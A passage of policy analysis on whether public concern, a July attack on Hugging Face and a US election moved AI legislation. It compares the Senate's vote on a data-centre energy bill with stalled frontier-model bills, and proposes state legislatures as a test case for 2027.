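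Public attention is harder to connect with any particular decision. It probably strengthened the case for a vote after the election, since candidates don't want to ignore a subject that half of voters call important. But on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and the electricity costs of data centres, while the bills on frontier models were still in committee or in draft. The energy bill advanced first even though senators introduced it in September, about two months after the FRONTIER Act. Senators may have been responding to the part of the exit-poll question that mattered most to voters, or may have found it easier to agree on energy.

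It is also too early to call the July attack a failed focusing event. Fewer than five months had passed by 4 December, whereas the Oil Pollution Act came 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. Seventeen months after the July attack would be December 2027. Hugging Face recovered from the attack, while television showed oil-covered beaches for weeks after the spill, so Congress may take longer to act on AI or may need a worse incident first.

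State legislatures could offer a cleaner comparison in 2027. Legislators in every state saw the same incidents and heard the same warnings from companies, but Democrats gained full control of only six state governments. If those six pass frontier AI laws and otherwise similar states don't, the election is a likely cause. If states under both parties pass them, shared causes such as the incidents become more plausible. Researchers would also need polls from each state to learn whether its voters had ranked AI higher before the legislature acted.
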